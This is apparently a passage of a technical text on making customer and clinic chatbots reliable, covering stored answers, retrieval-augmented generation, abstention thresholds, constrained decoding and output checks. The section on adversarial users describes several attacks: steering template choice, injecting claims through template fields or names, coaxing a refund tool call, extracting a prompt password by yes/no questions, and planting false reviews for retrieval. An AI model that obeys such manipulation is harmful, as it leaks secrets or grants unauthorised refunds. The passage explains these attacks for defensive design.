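Generated text can also return through the no-match reply, which is sent when the store has no answer to a question. Parlant lets developers replace the fixed sentence with code that composes a reply, and Google Cloud's *Generative fallback* describes a similar option for the company's own chatbots. A model that writes this reply has no approved text to rely on.

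Generated answers may be added to a chatbot after its prewritten version has been tested. Tessa was a chatbot for people with eating disorders, funded by the US National Eating Disorders Association. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead its development, told NPR (2023) that by design Tessa "couldn't go off the rails", because all its responses were prewritten. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran the software, added a generative-AI question-and-answer feature, which let Tessa give answers its creators had not intended. The association's chief executive said that Cass had done this without the association's knowledge or approval, but Cass's founder told NPR that the change was part of the contract. Either way, the tests of the prewritten version did not apply to the new answers.

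### Coverage and errors in a thousand questions

A made-up example shows how these errors add up. Suppose patients ask the clinic's strict system 1,000 questions, and the store holds a suitable answer to 800 of them, so coverage is 80%. All the stored answers are correct and current, and no template has a generative field.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
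| Covered by the store | 760 | 16 | 24 | 800 |
| Not covered | 0 | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All questions | 760 | 46 | 194 | 1,000 |

The system invents no sentences, but it gives 46 patients a wrong answer and 194 the no-match reply. About one in 18 of the 806 patients who get an answer gets a wrong one.

Nearly two thirds of the wrong answers come from the 200 questions that the store can't answer. For those, the system can only decline or make a mistake, and it makes a mistake 15% of the time, compared with 2% for the covered questions. Writing more answers therefore reduces both wrong answers and no-match replies. If the clinic raised its coverage to 95%, as the Gutter project did, and these rates stayed the same, there would be about 27 wrong answers and 71 no-match replies. The rates might change, though, because a larger store contains more sentences that are easy to confuse. A stricter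 threshold would also reduce the wrong answers, but it would lose some of the 760 right ones.

The example assumes a lower error rate than Traum and colleagues measured. At their rates, the 800 covered questions would produce 80 to 128 wrong answers instead of 16. Their system had to understand speech with 2015 technology, though, so a current model that reads typed messages would very likely do much better. They tested only questions with a suitable answer in the store, so their results can't be compared with the 30 wrong answers in the second row. If 2% of the 760 answers counted as right relied on stored text that had become outdated, another 15 patients would get a wrong answer.

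A model that writes freely might make fewer than 46 mistakes on the same questions and would probably answer many of the 194. The clinic would have to test both systems on its own patients' questions to find out. The strict system's mistakes are easier to correct, because staff can read the whole store and a correction to one template applies to everyone who receives it.

### Text generated in advance and checked by people

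A language model can help write the stored text without interacting with users. *Dialogic Learning in Child-Robot Interaction* (Malnatsky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of this approach for Leo, a robot that discussed books with 100 children aged 9 to 11. Each child read a different book and talked to Leo once a week for four weeks. Designers wrote the greetings, reading tips and overall script, but they also needed over 1,000 lines tailored to a particular child and book, which would have taken too long to write by hand.

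A language model wrote these lines before the sessions, using a summary of the book and a short profile of the child. Its instructions listed criteria such as accuracy, relevance and suitability for the child's age, and a model given a second prompt scored each line on the same criteria. Human moderators then rewrote weak lines or had the model generate new ones. For example, for a child who liked pirates and was reading *Peter Pan*, the model made a joke about pirates speaking "Arrrr-chaic English". The scoring model rated it too complex for the age group, and a moderator asked for another.

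Generating text in advance gives people time to remove a bad line before a child hears it, which is impossible when a model writes during the conversation. How many they catch depends on how carefully they read. Here, the moderators concentrated on lines with low scores and only glanced at the others. They therefore did not need to get to know 100 books, but they could easily miss a false statement about a plot. The writing model had only limited information about each book, so it might invent an event, and the scoring model might give the invention a high score. Malnatsky and colleagues do not report how many factual errors the children heard. Their preliminary impression is that the children found the conversations interesting and felt that Leo knew them.

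Lines written in advance also have to suit whatever the child says. In a sample conversation, Leo asks a child called Jip about Peter's flight to Neverland. Jip loved it, and Leo replies "I know, right?" If Jip had found the flight boring, that reply would have made no sense, so the script would need a separate branch for that answer.

### SafeGenChat: approved answers beside a model

Some designers also accept generated text to make up for the limited coverage of stored text. Başar and colleagues proposed a counselling chatbot in which stored and generated sentences compete, and a trained model picks the best one. They acknowledged that if both the writing and the selection were poor, the risk of harmful output could become intolerable.

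Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGenChat*, use rules to choose between stored and generated answers. Their test case is a chatbot about HIV. A rule-based part holds 47 question-and-answer pairs published by UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS, and can also decline to answer. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, writes its own answer with the two most similar stored pairs in its prompt. The program then decides which part's answer to send:

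1. If the estimated risk of the question is above 0.8, it uses the rule-based part.
2. If the rule-based part has handled fewer than 15 questions so far, it also uses the rule-based part.
3. Otherwise, it combines the model's confidence, its past accuracy and the risk of the question and answer into one score. If the score is not above 0.5, it uses the rule-based part.
4. If the model's answer passes and a reference answer exists, it compares the two. It sends the model's answer if their similarity is above 0.6, and otherwise uses the rule-based part.

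If there is no reference answer, the program skips the comparison and assumes the model is correct. Aydin and colleagues justify this by the model's good record on earlier questions. But a record on questions with a reference answer is weak evidence about questions without one, where the model is more likely to have to guess. Parlant's strict mode would send the no-match reply here.

The risk estimate is also crude because it comes from a list of keywords. The word "die" marks a question as unacceptable risk and "medication" marks it as high risk, while most other questions count as limited risk. If a patient asks "Can I skip my pills at weekends?", the program treats the question as limited risk unless "pills" is also on the list.

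The comparison with the reference answer measures only roughly how close the two texts are in meaning. It may well rate "You can stop taking the tablets" and "You cannot stop taking the tablets" as similar because they differ by one word, even though their meanings are opposite. Aydin and colleagues describe the system as preliminary and have not yet tested it extensively with users or measured how often it gives false answers.

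They tested whether IBM's Granite Guardian, an automatic harm detector, could replace the keywords. When given each question with its answer, it flagged three of the 47 UNAIDS pairs as harmful. With this detector, the chatbot would withhold approved health advice from some people who asked for it.

One of the flagged pairs also shows that approved text can be unsuitable for a chatbot. The question is whether two people who both have HIV can safely have unprotected sex. The answer tells them to follow "the advice given in question 11", with one exception. This works on a web page where question 11 is just above, but a chatbot user has never seen it. Someone therefore has to read every stored answer as a chat message before approving it, even if it comes from a trusted source.

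### What an adversarial user can still obtain

A user can't manipulate a fully closed strict system into producing a new insult, a made-up medical instruction or a discount that appears in no template. But the user can influence the draft, and therefore which template the system chooses. Someone could ask "Do you promise to refund me whatever happens?", hoping to get a stored "Yes, of course!" to screenshot. A template that repeats what it confirms, such as "Yes, we're open on Saturday", is much harder to misuse.

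Template fields can contain the user's own words. Suppose a template asks why the customer wants to return an item, and the model fills in the item's name. If the customer calls it "the laptop you promised to replace for free", the model may copy the whole phrase, and the shop's chatbot then appears to acknowledge the promise. Similarly, a customer who registers under the name "Your refund is approved" could make a greeting template appear to approve a refund. To prevent this, the program can take item names from the order record and check customer names before using them.

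Strict mode also restricts only what the agent says. In one of Parlant's examples, the template "Refund processed" requires a transaction ID from the refund tool. If a user who isn't entitled to a refund persuades the model to call that tool, the tool issues the refund and returns an ID, and the program sends a true confirmation. The "very verified" email address that got past Salesforce's refund agent could work here too, unless a gate checks the customer's identity first. A template that states an account balance has the same problem if the tool accepts any account number the user types.

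A model that can only choose among stored responses can still leak secrets from its prompt. Suppose the prompt contains an eight-letter password, and the stored responses include "Yes" and "No". A user can ask whether the first letter comes before N, then keep halving the range. Five questions are enough to find one of 26 letters, so 40 would reveal the whole password if the model answered truthfully each time. Every reply would be an approved response, so the developer has to leave the password out of the prompt to keep it safe.

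## Retrieved documents given to a model that writes its own answer

A store of approved answers covers only the questions that staff expected. The clinic's leaflets, price lists and policies cover many more, but they are not written as replies to patients. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches such documents for passages related to the patient's question and adds them to the prompt. A language model then writes an answer from those passages. The technique takes its name from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020).

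### From a question to an answer

Suppose a patient asks, "Can I have coffee before my cholesterol test?" The program does steps 1 and 2 below in advance and the rest when it receives her question.

1. Code splits the documents into short passages, or chunks. For example, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, split 2,642 pages of a wiki about the video game Minecraft into 11,612 chunks of about 1,500 characters.
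2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The same embedding model turns the question into a vector, and the program scores how closely each stored vector matches it.
4. The program keeps the chunks with the highest scores, often five. Many systems also run a keyword search and merge the two rankings, since embeddings can miss exact names and numbers.
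5. The program inserts the chunks and the question into a template, usually with an instruction to answer only from the passages.
6. The language model writes the answer.

The usual score in step 3 is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the chunk's vector d:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here ‖q‖ is the length of the vector, √(q₁² + … + qₙ²). A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

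Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the patient's question is (3, 4) and a leaflet passage about drinking only water before a cholesterol test is (4, 3). All the vectors in this example have length 5, so the passage scores (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. A notice about the coffee bar, at (0, 5), scores 20/25 = 0.80, and a passage about parking, at (−4, 3), scores 0. If the program keeps two chunks, the model receives the leaflet passage and the coffee bar notice.

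Steps 1 to 5 are deterministic, so the same question leads to the same prompt as long as the documents don't change, except that rounding in the embedding model can occasionally swap two chunks with almost equal scores. Step 6 uses sampling, so two patients who ask the same question can get different answers from the same passages. If a language model also rewrites the question before the search or decides whether to search again, sampling can change the passages too. The model can still add things that none of the passages contain, despite the instruction in step 5.

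### How a passage can fail

If the store does not contain the answer, a similarity search still returns the closest chunks it has, however poor the match. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool found a real case whose plaintiff was named William Luther and presented it as one of the judge's notable opinions.

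The right passage may also be in the store but rank too low. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine" in criminal law, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, a similar phrase with an unrelated meaning. In the Minecraft test, the search placed the needed chunk among the top five for 91% of the answerable questions. That figure probably overstates how well the search performs, because Thakur and colleagues had already discarded questions whose answers a more thorough search could not find.

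A chunk can match the question well but be out of date. In a trial before their main test, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about abortion law, and it applied the "undue burden" standard, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The case it cited was real and still valid, but it described the old standard. A program can filter out withdrawn documents before the search, which would help a clinic with old leaflets, but a filter for overturned cases would not have removed this one.

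Someone can also plant a false passage. If the clinic's assistant searches patient reviews as well as leaflets, anyone can post a review claiming that coffee is fine before a cholesterol test. A review worded like the question patients are likely to ask will score highly, so the model will receive it alongside the leaflets. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) imitates such an attack by replacing the answer in a correct passage with a plausible wrong one. Telling small models to abstain did not solve the problem. The test is hard because an altered passage need not look wrong. Some of the methods tested also have the model answer without any passages, for comparison. This might expose a false birthday if the model knows the real one, but no model has learned the clinic's fasting rules in training. The clinic is safer if the program searches only documents that clinic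 staff have checked.

Even when the passage is correct, the model may ignore it. Another tool, Ask Practical Law AI, answered a question about the undue burden standard as if it still applied. It cited three articles that discussed the end of that standard, including one with the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. The model may also misread the passage. In a case about the online game Second Life, the court described a company's announcement that players would own what they created. Westlaw's research tool reported the announcement as the court's ruling.

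### Legal research tools in 2024

Companies that sell legal research tools promoted RAG as the solution to fabrication. In February 2024, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised hallucination-free linked citations. Magesh and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, tested these claims with 202 questions. They publicly registered the questions before the main test so they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. The set included bar exam questions, disagreements between courts, recent changes in the law and questions with false premises.

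Legal experts graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main points. Another grader checked 48 answers independently and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
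| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered without any documents, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). RAG therefore seems to have helped, though the comparison is not entirely fair to GPT-4 because its prompt told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably led it to guess more often.

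Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI only because it left so many questions without a complete answer. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. It searches a smaller collection of articles by the company's lawyers, so it often lacked the necessary source.

The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Mistakes in reasoning about the retrieved text contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. A better search would have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which created more chances for error.

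LexisNexis's claim about its citations was true only in a narrow sense, because a link can lead to a real case that does not support the answer. This may be worse than citing an invented case, which a lawyer can discover by searching for it, because the lawyer has to read the real case to find the error.

### Measurements since then

These results describe products from spring 2024, and the researchers chose hard questions, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use today. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* advises caution with the study for this reason. It also reports that in April 2026 a US federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The brief shows that errors still happen, but a single case is not enough to estimate how often.

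LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports a newer comparison, using 210 legal research questions. Three specialised tools got 79% to 81% right, ChatGPT got 80% and lawyers got 71%. The specialised tools cited better sources than ChatGPT, but their legal databases did not make their answers more accurate. The comparison does not settle the matter for the largest vendors, because Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and vLex, another large vendor, withdrew.

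Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, measured where errors occur within an answer. They built eight systems by combining keyword search and embedding search with each of four language models. Each system answered 317 questions about the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and Luxembourg's civil code. The evaluation split each answer into single claims and counted the answer as hallucinated if it contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support.

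With keyword search and GPT-5, 20% of the answers about the GDPR and 8% of those about the civil code contained a hallucination. The worst systems, built on a small Llama model, reached nearly 50%. Most of the faulty answers contained only one unsupported claim. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the GDPR, only 1.5% of claims lacked support, but the average answer contained 18 claims. If errors were independent, an answer of that length would have a 1 − 0.985¹⁸, or about 24%, chance of containing at least one, which is close to the measured 20%. A developer can therefore reduce the number of faulty answers by making answers shorter, without changing the model or the search.

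The search method also mattered, but neither method was always better. GPT-5 hallucinated in 36% of its GDPR answers with embedding search and 20% with keyword search. For Mixtral on the civil code, embedding search instead reduced the rate from 41% to 14%.

Das and colleagues repeated the test on six of the systems with 142 questions written by a legal expert and concluded that the same patterns held. They did for the weak Llama systems, but not for the winner, GPT-5 with keyword search, which now hallucinated in 34% of its civil code answers, compared with 8.5% for the older GPT-4 with embedding search. The paper's stricter measure counts only claims that contradict the evidence, so it should never exceed the broader measure. Yet for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code questions, the stricter measure is 16.6% and the broader one is 8.3%, which makes the exact percentages doubtful.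 The newest model in the study, GPT-5, dates from 2025.

Questions with false premises caused particular trouble in the expert's set. One question in the original set asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, but the law contains no such requirement. The law may not explicitly rule it out either, so the model has to notice that the retrieved passages do not support the premise.

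### Sufficient context

Researchers need a way to judge whether retrieved passages contain enough information, so they can tell whether wrong answers come from the passages or from the model's use of them. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if they support at least one plausible answer to the question. A leaflet that tells patients to fast before a test is insufficient for the question "How long should I fast?", but would be sufficient if it also specified 12 hours.

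The test does not require anyone to know the correct answer, so a program can run it while a patient is waiting. It can detect that a passage is missing, but it does not protect against false passages, because a leaflet altered to specify two hours also counts as sufficient by this definition.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether retrieved passages were sufficient to answer a question, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then used it to sort questions from three standard datasets. In one dataset, the passages were insufficient for more than half the questions. The models they tested, all from 2024, gave wrong answers even when the passages were sufficient, and usually did so more often than they abstained. Better retrieval alone would not have prevented these errors.

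When the passages were insufficient, the strongest models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly. Sometimes they knew the answer from training, and sometimes they guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. A system that abstained whenever the passages were insufficient would lose these correct answers. A clinic that has promised to answer only from its own leaflets may accept this loss.

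### When added passages stop a model from abstaining

Joren and colleagues also found that models declined to answer less often when given passages. The share of questions declined fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Part of this drop is desirable, since a model with the right passage can answer. Worryingly, though, the models often gave a wrong answer when the passages were insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text, even if it doesn't contain the answer, may make a model more confident.

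In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly with 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer. The unanswerable questions were about the future, rested on a false assumption, such as that tigers lay eggs, or were ambiguous, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?" Nine models answered with and without a search tool. On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions by about 13 percentage points and lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones by about 7.

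Most of the drop in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 61% to 28%. The average for the other eight fell only from about 53% to 50%. The more serious problem is that those eight answered about half of the unanswerable questions whether or not they could search.

Thakur and colleagues found the opposite effect in October 2026. They gave 27 models 700 questions that the Minecraft wiki could answer and 300 about things added to the wiki after the stored copy was made. One question asked how much protection copper horse armour gives. The correct answer is 4 points, but the stored pages covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the passages did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B said that the item did not exist and so would give 0 points.

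The test covered 40 configurations, with some models run both with and without extended reasoning. In cases where the models should have abstained, they did so on average 17% of the time without retrieved passages and 56% with them, which still left a 44% failure rate. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 24% to 69% with the passages.

The two studies probably disagree because they asked different kinds of unanswerable questions. A model can identify a question about who will win an election in 2075 as unanswerable without documents, so search results can only distract it. For the question about copper armour, a list of every other kind of armour helps the model detect that copper is missing. Xie and colleagues also found that models abstained more when the search results indicated that the answer was unknown. The clinic could therefore add a page listing the tests it does not offer,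 so that a patient who asks about one of them does not get a guess based on a similar test.

Both studies also found that more searching makes abstention worse. In the Minecraft test, letting the model request up to two more rounds of search lowered the rate of correct abstention from 56% to 46%, while accuracy hardly changed. In one example, GPT-OSS 120B first responded that it had no information about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After more searching, it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes.

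The models differed widely. These results are for a single search:

| Model | Abstained when the answer was missing | Attempted an answer when the wiki had one | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 95.7% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 95.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 97.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, with extended reasoning | 15.6% | 99.9% | 76.3% |

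The first two models, run here without extended reasoning, abstained most reliably, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also declined about a fifth of the questions that were answerable from the wiki. Gemma 4 31B balanced answering and abstaining better, though it had also helped to check the questions and grade the answers. Qwen3.5 27B was as accurate as Gemini 3 Flash but almost never abstained. Larger models were more accurate, but abstention was not significantly related to size or release date, so a developer cannot assume that a newer model will decline when it should.

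These figures are limited evidence about the best models at the end of 2026. Thakur and colleagues did not test any of the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They also counted a model's denial that a new item existed as a failure, although the prompt did not warn that the game might have changed. When they counted such denials as abstentions instead, a single search still helped and further searching still did harm, but the results for release date and extended reasoning changed.

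Models can also decline to answer when the retrieved passages contain enough information. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking did so in 12% of cases. The benchmark found that many models filled gaps in the evidence with plausible statements, especially when they could draw on general knowledge.

### Setting a threshold for abstention

The models do not abstain reliably on their own, so a developer can have a program decide when to abstain by comparing a score with a threshold, as the system that played Pinchas Gutter's recordings did.

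The score that takes the least compute is the cosine similarity between the question and the best-matching chunk. If it falls below a threshold such as 0.6, the program shows the patient a message saying it has no information and never calls the model. This gate works for questions far from anything in the store. It does little for the question about copper armour, because the cosine measures only how close a chunk is in subject, and passages about iron and gold armour match closely without containing the answer.

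Joren and colleagues score the answer instead, using two signals. One is the model's own estimate of its confidence. For the smaller open models, they generated 20 answers to each question and asked the model repeatedly whether they were correct. For commercial models, where so many calls would cost too much, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each. The other signal is a yes-or-no judgement by a smaller model of whether the passages are sufficient. A simple formula, logistic regression, combines the two:

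score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficient))

The value of "sufficient" is 1 or 0. The developer fits a, b and c to questions with graded answers, so that the score estimates the chance that an answer is right. The developer then tries different thresholds on graded questions and picks one that gives an acceptable balance between wrong answers and unanswered questions. This invented example shows what happens to 100 patient questions:

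| Threshold | Right answers | Wrong answers | Unanswered | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 22 | 0 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 73 | 11 | 16 | 87% |
| 0.75 | 57 | 3 | 40 | 95% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 removes 11 wrong answers and 5 right ones. Raising it to 0.75 removes another 8 wrong answers and 16 right ones. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good, the net benefit is 73 − 11 = 62 at 0.5 and 57 − 3 = 54 at 0.75, so the lower threshold is better. If a wrong answer is three times as bad, the net benefits are 40 and 48, so the higher threshold is better. The clinic might use 0.5 for questions about parking and a much higher threshold for questions about medication.

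Adding the sufficiency signal to confidence made the answers more accurate in many cases when the share of questions answered was held fixed. The largest gain was over 10%, for Google's Gemma 27B on HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from several passages. On another dataset, where Gemma got fewer than one question in five right, the signal made no difference.

Training a model to abstain involves a similar trade-off. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a model trained to decline when its evidence is insufficient. It abstained on 89% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 36% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. A threshold, however, lets the clinic adjust this trade-off without retraining the model.

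If an update makes the model overconfident, the same threshold lets more wrong answers through, so the developer has to retest the threshold on graded questions. A planted review about coffee could pass at any practical threshold, because it fully answers the patient's question and may contain nothing that lowers the model's confidence.

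## Limits on wording and checks before release

With an abstention threshold, a program either releases or withholds an entire answer. It can also block certain words while the model is writing, and compare the finished text with a leaflet or a database before the patient sees it.

### Blocking tokens as the model writes

In constrained decoding, the program removes every token that would break a given list, pattern or grammar. The model computes its probabilities as usual. The program then works out which tokens could still lead to valid output, sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1 again. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the new probability of an allowed token s, which in simplified notation is

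P_C(s | text so far) = P(s | text so far) / Z

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to all the allowed tokens. The program repeats this for every token.

Developers mostly use the method to produce JSON, a format of named fields such as `{"doctor": "Okafor", "time": "10:30"}` that other programs can read. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues) calls the method the dominant technology for enforcing structured output.

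Suppose the clinic's current doctors are Okafor, Lindqvist and Patel, and a patient has booked with Dr Okafor. When the model reaches the "doctor" field, it gives Smith 40%, Okafor 30%, Lindqvist 20% and Patel 10%. (These figures are invented, and a good model would give a much higher probability to a name it has just read.) The program removes Smith, who isn't on the clinic's list. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.6, which is Z, and dividing by Z gives 50% for Okafor, 33% for Lindqvist and 17% for Patel. The model can no longer name someone who doesn't work at the clinic, but it still names the wrong doctor half the time.

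Names that begin with the same token cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the model favours Dr Patterson, who left last month, and that "Patterson" and "Patel" both begin with the token "Pat". The program has to allow "Pat" because it could lead to "Patel". Once the model has chosen "Pat", the program permits only "el", so the output names Patel even though the model favoured Patterson.

| Name | Model alone | List enforced token by token | List enforced on whole names |
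|---|---|---|---|
| Patterson | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Okafor | 30% | 30% | 55% |
| Lindqvist | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Patel | 5% | 50% | 9% |

Patel goes from the least likely name to the most likely. The error is also harder to catch, because a search of the staff list would have rejected "Dr Patterson" but accepts "Dr Patel". Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) note in *The Format Tax* that programs can only approximate the whole-output version for a large grammar. With three names, though, the program can score each complete name, as Wake and Wagle's robot planner did with its options.

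The list also has to contain the right answer. If nobody has added a new doctor to it, the assistant cannot name her, and without an option such as "none of these" it has to name someone else. The prompt should ask for the same words that the list allows. Nguyen and colleagues asked four small models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but let them output only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy was about 6 to 9 points lower than when the program allowed the labels in the prompt.

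As with Rasa's commands, valid output can still be wrong, and *The Constraint Tax* (2026) identifies this as the error to worry about.

### Do format limits make models reason worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that such limits can also cause errors. They gave models school maths problems, puzzles about the last letters of names, and stories in which people swap objects. The models generally did worse when answering in JSON than in ordinary prose, and stricter limits usually did more harm. On classification tasks, such as choosing among 49 diagnoses, the limits often helped.

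Part of the harm came from the order of the fields. On the letter puzzles, every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning came too late to help. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove in *CRANE* that a strict grammar can also limit which problems a model can solve, given a widely held assumption in complexity theory. A model does only a limited amount of computation per token, so if the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model must decide in one step. Some problems need more, such as determining whether any route connects two points in a large network. Their method lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only to the parts that need it, which raised accuracy by up to 10 points.

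Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, blames the prompts instead. Kurt writes for .txt, a company that specialises in constrained decoding, but the criticism is easy to check. One of the JSON prompts told the model to use "the tool" without saying what the tool was or mentioning JSON. With improved prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with constraints than without on all three tasks, for example 77% against 73% on the letter puzzles.

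Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, confirmed this for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini. On the stories about swapped objects, GPT-4o-mini scored 95% in prose and 90% in constrained JSON. With three worked examples in the prompt, it scored 93% in prose and 66% in constrained JSON. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, complain that studies of output format often report only harm or only benefit.

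Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Across six open models, asking lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Accuracy fell significantly in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and 36 of them already had that loss before the program blocked any tokens. Enforcement raised the share of outputs in the right format from 56% to 92% but did not raise accuracy.

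Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost little or no accuracy. GPT-5.4 nano did well with JSON, but its accuracy on maths problems fell by 59 points when the program enforced XML, another format with named fields. It sometimes produced valid XML but filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints," instead of solving the problem.

Nguyen and colleagues (October 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared eleven open models with and without constraints, using the same prompt and required format, and found that accuracy was the same or higher with constraints. They also proved from the formula that if the list or grammar allows the right answer, dividing by Z cannot lower that answer's probability. But the proof assumes that the model has already finished reasoning and that the constraint applies only to the answer, so it does not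 cover a model that has to reason inside a JSON field.

The two 2026 studies also scored badly formatted output differently. Lee and colleagues tried to recover a right answer from it, while Nguyen and colleagues counted it as wrong. Under the stricter rule, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on the maths problems in unconstrained JSON and 86.7% with constraints, largely because a program could read almost none of its unconstrained replies. The stricter rule is more relevant to a clinic whose booking system must read the output.

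Some of the gains came from correcting answers rather than making them easier to read. In one letter puzzle, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". Requiring exactly four letters produced "oyaa". This requirement raised Llama 3 8B's score from 53.6% to 71.0%, the largest gain of this kind.

On this evidence, the clinic should let the model reason first and constrain only the fields that another program will read. Lee and colleagues did this with a second model call, which recovered most of the lost accuracy but roughly doubled the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does it in one call by turning on the constraints when the model produces a trigger token. This made every output valid and added only 5 to 20 tokens.

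### Comparing a draft with its sources

A program can check quotations in a finished draft without understanding them. It finds each passage in quotation marks, standardizes spaces and line breaks, and searches the leaflet for the same words. It blocks the draft if they are missing, so it catches any quotation that was invented or has a changed word.

An exact quotation can still mislead. If the leaflet contains the sentence "Do not drink coffee before the test", the quotation "drink coffee before the test" passes a check for exact wording. The program can prevent this by accepting only whole sentences. As with stored answers, the model can still quote a true sentence about the wrong test, and it can add a false sentence outside the quotation marks.

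For a booking, the program can extract the doctor, date and time from the draft and compare them with the booking record. If the draft says Tuesday and the record says Thursday, the program blocks the draft. Extraction is the hard part, because a model can write a time as "10:30", "half past ten" or "mid-morning".

Kurt's analysis of the letter puzzles shows how much measured accuracy can depend on how answers are extracted. A strict search pattern found right answers in only 35% of one set of replies, because it missed answers written like "AAA R". Tam and colleagues had used a second model to extract the answers, and it found right ones in 57% of the replies. With a few more hand-written patterns, the search found them in 61%. But Kurt wrote those patterns after reading the replies, so they would probably miss more answers in a new set.

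A reply such as "You're all set!" contains no doctor, date or time to compare with the record, so at the confirmation step the program should block any draft in which it cannot find all three. If the program instead fills in a template from the record, it doesn't have to extract these details from a draft.

A program that checks numbers in advice needs to do more than search for them in the source. Suppose a leaflet tells patients to fast for 12 hours before a cholesterol test and 8 hours before a glucose test. If the program only checks that each number in the draft appears in the leaflet, it will accept "fast for 8 hours" as an answer about cholesterol. To catch the error, the program needs a table that links each test to its fasting time. With that table, it could also answer the question without a model.

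### CAAF: rules that code evaluates

Other rules need a calculation. Zhang (2026), in *Harness as an Asset*, points out that valid JSON can still specify a speed of 120 km/h in heavy rain. Zhang's Convergent AI Agent Framework (CAAF) checks engineering designs for errors of this sort:

1. A model splits the task into parts, and a separate model call works on each part with only the data it needs.
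2. Ordinary code tests each result against a file of rules. It returns pass or fail, along with the numbers that caused a failure.
3. After a failure, a reviewing model turns the error into an instruction, such as to reduce the speed to 50 km/h. The program marks values that have passed as read-only in the next prompt, and the first model tries again, up to three times.
4. The program combines the parts and tests them against all the rules. If the reviewing model concludes that no solution exists, the program stops and asks a person which rule to relax.

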